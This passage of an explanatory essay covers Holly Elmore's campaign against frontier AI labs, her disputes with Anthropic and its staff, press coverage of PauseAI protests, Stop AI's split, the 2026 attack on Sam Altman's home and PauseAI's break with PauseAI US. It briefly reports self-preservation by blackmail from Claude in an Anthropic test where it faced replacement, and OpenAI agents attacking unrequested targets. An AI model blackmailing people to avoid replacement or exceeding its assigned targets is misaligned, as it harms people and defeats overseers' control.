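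Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed Elmore for *Foom*, had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith until her reply made him wonder whether he was being too forgiving. In the passage Elmore quoted in her post *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, he said her opinions help people judge their own with more certainty, whether or not they agree with her. Under the same post, a reader who thought Carlsmith had probably made a mistake asked whether Elmore had ever explained why he was a sellout.

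Carlsmith has kept writing about slowing AI since he joined Anthropic. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he notes that he works there but speaks only for himself. However, writing an essay his employer permits is much easier than opposing one of the company's decisions.

Elmore has been harsher about Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher best known for shaping Claude's character, whom she called one of the most "egocentric, hubristic people ever". Her underlying objection is that one company has no right to choose the values of a system that may end up with power over everyone. Shapira replied that Askell leads a team and can take feedback from many people. He was more concerned that Anthropic encourages people to treat a pleasant personality in today's Claude as progress on controlling superintelligence. Carlsmith had himself asked who should have a say in designing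 such minds.

### Amodei's bus and Anthropic's record

In the clip Dawson played, Dario Amodei told Fox News that six or seven American companies were working on AI. He said that if his company stopped, the others would continue, and if they all stopped, China would win. He concluded that nobody could stop the bus, but people might still steer it. Elmore called this "the most exculpating narrative" and accused him of lying. She said he knew that governments could act, and that shutting Anthropic down would do more than asking politicians to regulate it.

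Amodei may be right that one company stopping alone would not end the race. The treaty Elmore wants might still end it, because it would bind his competitors too.

Elmore also accused Amodei of asking for regulation in public while "an army of lobbyists" opposed it in private, especially in the states. She gave no example on WXXI, but with Shapira she cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. She said lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic had argued that companies should be liable only above a threshold of $500 million in damage or, she thought, 500 deaths. The $500 million figure was in the bill from the start. Anthropic did ask legislators to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed another California bill, SB 53. This record supports the charge that Anthropic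 weakened one bill, but not that it lobbies against state regulation in general.

She has a stronger case on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about what the company would do if its models reached certain levels of danger. In the 2023 forum debate, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued to her for conditional promises of this kind. Elmore says Anthropic has since dropped two versions of the policy and largely given up on the approach, yet Hubinger still works there. Carlsmith, writing about earlier revisions, thought they might have been reasonable but agreed that they showed the limits of relying on voluntary policies. Elmore seems to be out of date on non-disparagement agreements. She told Shapira that Anthropic makes staff sign them, but Carlsmith had written months earlier that the company had discontinued its secret ones and stopped enforcing those already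 signed.

Amodei's position moved closer to Elmore's during 2026. In January, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By June, Anthropic believed the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In a statement quoted by Sloan (2026) in *The architecture of a pause*, the company promised research into how developers could verify that others had stopped.

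On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. He asked AI companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate on safety standards, and asked the American government to seek agreements abroad. These could range from a ban on the most obviously malicious uses, such as bioweapons, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to a full pause. McKay pointed out that Amodei supported a full pause but thought it unlikely, and that his first three steps would do little by themselves to slow AI development.

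Amodei still considered the 2023 pause letter premature, because models then could not act as coherent agents. According to Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), he changed his mind because AI had begun helping to build its successors across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He said he became convinced within a few months. That supports Elmore's case for campaigning before the danger is clear.

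Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast", while Elmore wants no progress at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argued that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. This defends having careful people build AI, but their care offers little protection from a careless competitor unless governments regulate everyone.

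Robert Wright recorded Elmore's latest dated interview on 30 July, before Amodei published his September essay. But she had already told Shapira that she suspected Anthropic of talking about an option to pause in order to calm its own employees. Coxon resigned only days before the essay was published, which fits Elmore's theory. The timing does not show that Amodei was insincere, since he may have both wanted to reassure staff and believed what he wrote.

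In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) recommends holding the idealists at Anthropic to their ideals and celebrating when they live up to them. Elmore, by contrast, told Dawson that even well-meaning employees deserve no praise. If critics condemn a company whatever it does, it has less to gain from behaving well. But praise can also earn a company trust that outlasts its promises, as Elmore thinks happened with the scaling policy.

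### Shaming the "enablers"

In the mid-2026 *Doom Debates* episode, Shapira asked whether campaigners should publicly shame people who join AI companies. By then Elmore was also criticising people who only defended the companies, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed weekly analyses of AI and puts his P(doom) at about 70 percent. Elmore said that he gushes about Claude and had become like a bank regulator whose friends all work at the bank. She recalled that when she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping its safety commitments, he answered, "When they have a minute to breathe."

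Shapira asked Elmore if Mowshowitz was consistently positive about Anthropic, and she said yes. She was wrong, since Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticised Amodei for narrowing the options under discussion and attacking people who speak too plainly. Her more modest point, that people who depend on Claude every day will find it harder to want it stopped, may still hold. She saw this when the White House in effect froze the release of Anthropic's Fable model and many safety researchers took the company's side. Shapira also had doubts about the freeze, because he thought Fable was useful and not close to causing a catastrophe, but he came to agree with her that society should practise stopping before the danger is obvious.

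Shapira objected mainly to Elmore's guesses about motives. When the policy analyst Dean Ball joined OpenAI, Elmore said Ball would have preferred Anthropic. Shapira told her she didn't know that, and she admitted she was speculating. She had earlier called Ball a traitor over a clip in which he said he preferred AI companies usurping power to the American government "taking over the world", because the companies would build healthier institutions. Elmore took this as support for a coup, but Shapira thought Ball might only have been defending private power against the state.

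Shapira wanted Elmore to separate her argument that joining an AI company is wrong from her theories about the insecurities of the people who join. He thought the argument was useful, and few others were willing to make it, but he objected that the theories would sometimes be mistaken and would give people a reason to ignore the argument. Elmore answered that the industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt, a habit she calls "toxic charity". She said that if she politely asked these researchers whether they had considered the risks, they would say they had been thinking about AI safety for ten years. She thinks touching on an insecurity is more likely to make them examine themselves.

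She takes the same approach in a blog post on what she calls "Holly's Basilisk", asking AI company staff to imagine that the world pauses AI, recognises the danger and puts them on trial, as the Allies tried Nazi leaders for crimes that no law had defined beforehand. Elmore said that it would be just to jail people who knowingly took such risks, but that she was not proposing a law and opposed vigilante justice. Shapira preferred to ban the work first and punish only those who broke the ban. Elmore's version might also discourage cooperation, since people who expect prison after a pause have a reason to resist one. She partly anticipated this, and suggested that a government might waive jail in return for help with safety.

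Elmore's approach has lost her at least one important ally, Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wants an international treaty. By her account, he objected to her naming company employees and compared it to executing prisoners of war. He told her he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement, and the conversation more or less ended their relationship. Elmore replied that the employees were not her prisoners and were still building AI. Her relations with the institute were already poor. She said it had never supported PauseAI US and sometimes took two months to comment on an open letter she had already published.

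Elmore also doesn't apply the standard evenly. Shapira pointed out that he praises Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and owns shares in AI companies such as Google, and asked why she hadn't attacked him. She disapproved of the investments but noted that he doesn't cover new models in detail, and conceded that their friendship might be making her lenient.

There is also a practical case for safety work inside companies. Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment in which Claude, facing replacement in a fictional office, resorted to blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a team member as saying that they wanted a result vivid enough to make policymakers notice the risk. If it worked, an AI company's own staff helped make the case for restricting AI companies. Outsiders can run similar tests on released models, but they depend on the companies for access to newer ones, and Elmore herself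 calls that dependence unacceptable.

There is little evidence on whether shaming works. Rorvig reconsidered his view of Carlsmith, but Carlsmith stayed at Anthropic. Mowshowitz said publicly that Elmore's criticism had been hard on him, and she complained that he showed no sign of having learned from it. Coxon did resign, but no evidence links his decision to Elmore. In the conversation with Shapira, she named nobody who had left an AI company, or turned down a job at one, because of what she said.

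Shapira suggested that people with offers from Anthropic could act together and set conditions for joining, such as the right to say publicly that somebody should stop the company. Elmore liked the idea but doubted that conditions would mean much to a company that had already abandoned its own commitments.

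## How the press has covered Elmore and the protests

Elmore did not expect reporters to take much interest in her first protest, outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. She told The Inside View that 25 people came and that she "almost couldn't handle" the attention. She suspected that many journalists already had something to say about Meta and used the protest as an occasion to say it.

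### Meta and the British summit, 2023

The protesters wanted Meta to stop publishing the weights of its Llama models. A company that keeps its weights private can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and filter its inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can remove those protections, and Meta cannot take back a model once it is public. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) asked Meta to stop before it released anything more dangerous.

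The press picked up Elmore's phrase "irreversible proliferation". The magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, extracted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, used it in a headline but soon added that other people thought only openness could earn the public's trust. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) simply printed the organisers' press release, in which Elmore called for governments to regulate AI "like we regulate pharmaceuticals or airplanes". DailyAI reported a banner reading "Don't open source doomsday" and quoted Elmore calling the release of weights "a dangerous policy", but its writer ended by doubting that a select few should control the technology.

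DailyAI did not mention that Elmore was also campaigning for a halt at OpenAI and Google. A protest about Meta's model weights made her look like an ally of the companies that kept theirs secret.

On 21 October 2023, PauseAI and its partners protested in seven places in six countries ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, billed it as the largest AI safety protest so far. Her own group, wearing orange shirts, met in a San Francisco park and asked that the summit stick to safety and not drift into promoting the industry. She said each of her first two protests cost about $2,000, not counting her salary.

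The second protest got less press than Elmore had hoped. She thought the novelty had worn off, and that reporters could not easily see a conflict when people in a Californian park were aiming their protest at a meeting in another country. She admitted that she had "not cracked what makes the media interested", but the limited coverage was part of why she chose a company as her next target.

### OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2024

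As staff left work on 12 February 2024, dozens of protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters urged the engineers to quit. PauseAI and No AGI organised the protest, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Elmore, speaking for PauseAI, asked for "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Sam Kirchner, who led No AGI, did not want anyone to build AGI even if it was safe, because he feared that people would lose the meaning they find in work.

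A month earlier, OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and it was then reported to be taking the Pentagon as a client. Elmore had been planning a more general protest. She told The Inside View that the military client would be the "news peg" for reporters, but the real reason for choosing OpenAI was that it led the field.

Several outlets picked up the protest's military angle. PauseAI's list of its press coverage includes one headline about the protest's focus on military work and another in which OpenAI staff are told to "stop working with Pentagon". Other headlines made the event sound like a siege. In NewsBytes, the protesters "surround" the office and call for a boycott of AI, and in Futurism they "swarm" the office.

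Elmore first wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter, when it had changed only the rules for its public products. She corrected this before the protest, but a forum user named Mikhail thought the corrected version was still misleading. OpenAI had announced work on open-source cybersecurity and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, and its policy still forbade using its models to develop weapons. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore called the wrong description "a very unfortunate mistake" and said Mikhail's criticism had hurt her because it read like an accusation of lying. She decided to have her first employee check everything she sent out.

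Michaël Trazzi had warned Elmore on The Inside View that it seemed risky to accuse OpenAI without knowing what it was doing for the Pentagon. She asked whether campaigners should wait for certainty when companies withhold the facts. That is a fair reply when the facts are hidden, but Max, another speaker in the same conversation, already knew that the work concerned cybersecurity. He objected anyway because OpenAI had shown it would move closer to the military without warning. A protest on that ground would have been easier to defend.

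### Her case for lawful protest

Elmore thinks protest conveys the danger correctly because outsiders judge a warning's seriousness by how the people giving it behave, and a protest makes clear who objects to whom. She asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives going to the same parties and dating one another. Someone who saw that would reasonably conclude that the activists did not mean what they said. In her view, the public sees something similar when people who fear AI work happily alongside the companies building it.

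A very small protest might suggest that hardly anyone is worried. Elmore knew that many people in technology find an empty-looking event humiliating. She answered that everything she had organised began small and grew, and that people in the street usually understood the problem faster than she expected.

Elmore also hoped to influence OpenAI's employees. She believed that some people she knew there would never have taken their jobs if the work had carried a stigma, and she thought even a few people standing outside the office often enough might create one. Trazzi doubted it, pointing out that OpenAI's staff had rallied behind Sam Altman in November 2023 under worldwide attention. He expected a crowd outside the office to make them angry. Elmore conceded that her disapproval would not outweigh a job they loved, but hoped it might sway people who were still undecided.

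Elmore ruled out disruption mostly for practical reasons. PauseAI was one of the first groups in the field, and she wanted its conduct to be "unimpeachable". She ruled out violence altogether, but she did not think disruption was always wrong, and could imagine a more radical group doing stunts. Her example was PETA, the animal rights organisation. People used to tell her that her vegetarianism was fine as long as she wasn't like PETA, and she thought that in making that comparison they had shifted their idea of what was acceptable without noticing.

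Some PauseAI members wanted to go further. A *WIRED* report, summarised in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, described a discussion on PauseAI's Discord server about sit-ins and about protesters chaining themselves to the doors of AI companies. One member thought that would probably not be too disruptive.

### Stop AI and the November 2025 lockdown

Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to do that kind of thing, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI. Elmore said of the split, "I kicked them out." The three resulting organisations have similar names but quite different rules.

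| Organisation | Founded by | Aim | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma, in the Netherlands, 2023 | Temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI | Legal protests, petitions, lobbying |
| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | Worldwide halt until AI is safe | Legal protests, lobbying Congress |
| Stop AI | Kirchner and Reichstadter, 2024 | Permanent global ban on superintelligence | Nonviolent protest, including breaking the law |

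On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. According to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, police had received a call about a man allegedly making threats nearby, and internal OpenAI messages linked him to Stop AI. WIRED did not name him and could not reach him for comment. Stop AI then named Kirchner in a public statement. It said he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused him access to funds. The group had expelled him and told the police it was worried, though it knew of no specific threat. That morning its members had found his home unlocked and no sign of him. He was still missing in April 2026.

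PauseAI US condemned threats of violence in its own statement and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to obey the law, and it plans protests with the authorities and building security. Organisers turn away signs that could suggest violence even by accident, including any with pictures of blood, and assign one volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. PauseAI US also disclosed in the statement that it had organised the February 2024 protest with Kirchner.

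A week after the lockdown, Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* mentioned the joint protest, along with PauseAI US's denial of any later connection. The guide otherwise distinguished carefully between the groups. Even so, PauseAI members complained in the comments that Transformer had labelled them "anti-AI". One wrote that they were against AGI, which was completely different, and another that most members thought of themselves as techno-optimists. On 28 November Transformer added a note that the groups did not all oppose every form of AI.

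### The spring of 2026

The following March, protesters marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported a crowd of nearly 200, eight times as many as at the Meta protest. One participant's account is titled *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. The organisers, under the banner "Stop the AI Race", wanted companies to promise publicly to pause if the risks became too great, with all the leading developers stopping together. PauseAI members marched, but the demand differed slightly from Elmore's because it relied on promises from the companies.

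In April Elmore flew to Washington to prepare a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebomb.

On 10 April someone attacked Sam Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, who allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had belonged to PauseAI's public Discord server, and some commentators called him a PauseAI activist.

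PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and set out what the group knew about the suspect. He had joined its server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does with banned users. The moderator stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

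Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, covered the two groups for *Fortune* five days after the attack. Her headline called them "the anti-AI groups facing questions", using a label PauseAI members had objected to in November. The article was more careful. It described PauseAI US as a separate organisation, explained the split with Stop AI and reported that both PauseAI and Stop AI had condemned the violence. Stop AI said the suspect had joined its online forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after someone told him yes, according to the group.

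Elmore told Goldman that she had spent the week switching between work that made her proud ("democratic change through democratic means") and questions about a horrible event. She felt "really smeared". She said she had no reason to think the suspect had much to do with PauseAI, and that the Discord server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. She expected people to find it harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush" as they learned more about AI.

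Goldman sometimes used "Pause AI" for both organisations, as Elmore's own group did in its November statement. Stop AI had also joined the San Francisco protest in March, so onlookers would have seen its members alongside PauseAI's.

Goldman hardly mentioned the Capitol demonstration in the article and reported neither its size nor its demands, though a photograph of Elmore at a recent demonstration there, supplied by PauseAI US, ran under the headline about the attack. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) gives a fuller picture of this side of the movement. Its writer attended a PauseAI gathering with lobbying training, meetings and a protest, was impressed by local organisers who kept going back to their representatives, and found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected.

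The most serious accusation in Goldman's article came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She said that Elmore had not encouraged violence, but that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which John Sherman interviews Elmore, who holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI".

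Elmore's replies about membership and servers don't answer this, because a person can take an idea from a movement without joining it. PauseAI came closer by arguing that without peaceful organisations, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The suspect had found such an organisation and, if the charges are right, it did not restrain him. Other people may have calmed down after going to a protest or writing to Congress, but nobody can count them.

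Weiss-Blatt's argument would apply to any urgent warning, true or false, so it doesn't show whether campaigners should give this one. It does give them a reason to choose their words and associates carefully, as Sherman's case illustrates. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, which had hired him in 2025, parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. Goldman also quoted Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism. Lubrano warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring peaceful critics could itself cause resentment.

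### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

PauseAI responded to the violence partly by softening its tone. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it asked its community to be respectful and act in good faith. Its leaders were also distancing themselves from Elmore. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI US as "a distinct entity" with a different approach.

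Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI went further and announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It said it would keep criticising harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. The LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes passages from the announcement.

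Many commenters who disliked Elmore's methods thought this reasoning was poor. One called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. Yudkowsky did not endorse every reason PauseAI gave, but said that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change his organisation's name. Shapira had already told Elmore on air that she judged people too subjectively, but he still thought that by going so far she made it easier for him and others to speak plainly. Another commenter expected PauseAI US to shut down for lack of money.

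Commenters in the thread then discussed her call to try AI company staff as the Allies tried Nazi leaders. One considered it a call for state violence. Others replied that societies hold trials instead of resorting to violence, which is closer to what Elmore wrote, since she opposes vigilante justice. But the comparison is odd, because the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced men to death, while Elmore's organisation checks placards for pictures of blood.

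In April, PauseAI dismissed attempts to link peaceful advocacy with a violent individual as "opportunistic". By September it had accepted part of its critics' case, arguing that harsh words about people undermine nonviolence. Weiss-Blatt's complaint was about predictions of extinction, but it rests on a similar idea that rhetoric can make violence more likely.

### Scientist, campaigner, critic or doomer

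Introductions to Elmore, including Goldman's and The Inside View's, often mention her Harvard doctorate, which makes her sound like a scientist with a warning. But the doctorate is in evolutionary biology, and she relies on other people for technical questions about AI.

The WXXI interview, titled *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe*, presented her as a democratic campaigner. She described herself the same way to *Fortune*, but that description captures little of the side of her that called Joe Carlsmith a sellout. *Foom*'s phrase, "the moral critic of the AI industry", fits that side well, but a reader who knew only the phrase might not guess that she also trains volunteers and lobbies Congress.

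Elmore's side resents the label "anti-AI" more than any other. It is wrong as a description of the policy, because a pause would leave existing systems in use. It has some basis as a description of the coalition, since PauseAI US also welcomes people who object to the AI already on sale.

Critics could also call her a "doomer", Weiss-Blatt's word for people like Yudkowsky. She usually avoids discussing extinction with strangers, but the sign she held up in Sherman's film, which had room for only one claim, was about extinction.

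The harshest description of Elmore is that she and others are manufacturing a panic. This criticism draws attention to the harm that frightening predictions may do to vulnerable people, a subject campaigners would rather avoid. But "panic" also implies that there is little to fear, and Weiss-Blatt's evidence about a documentary and a Discord server is irrelevant to whether that is true. The word became harder to defend in September 2026, when Dario Amodei also asked for slower progress.
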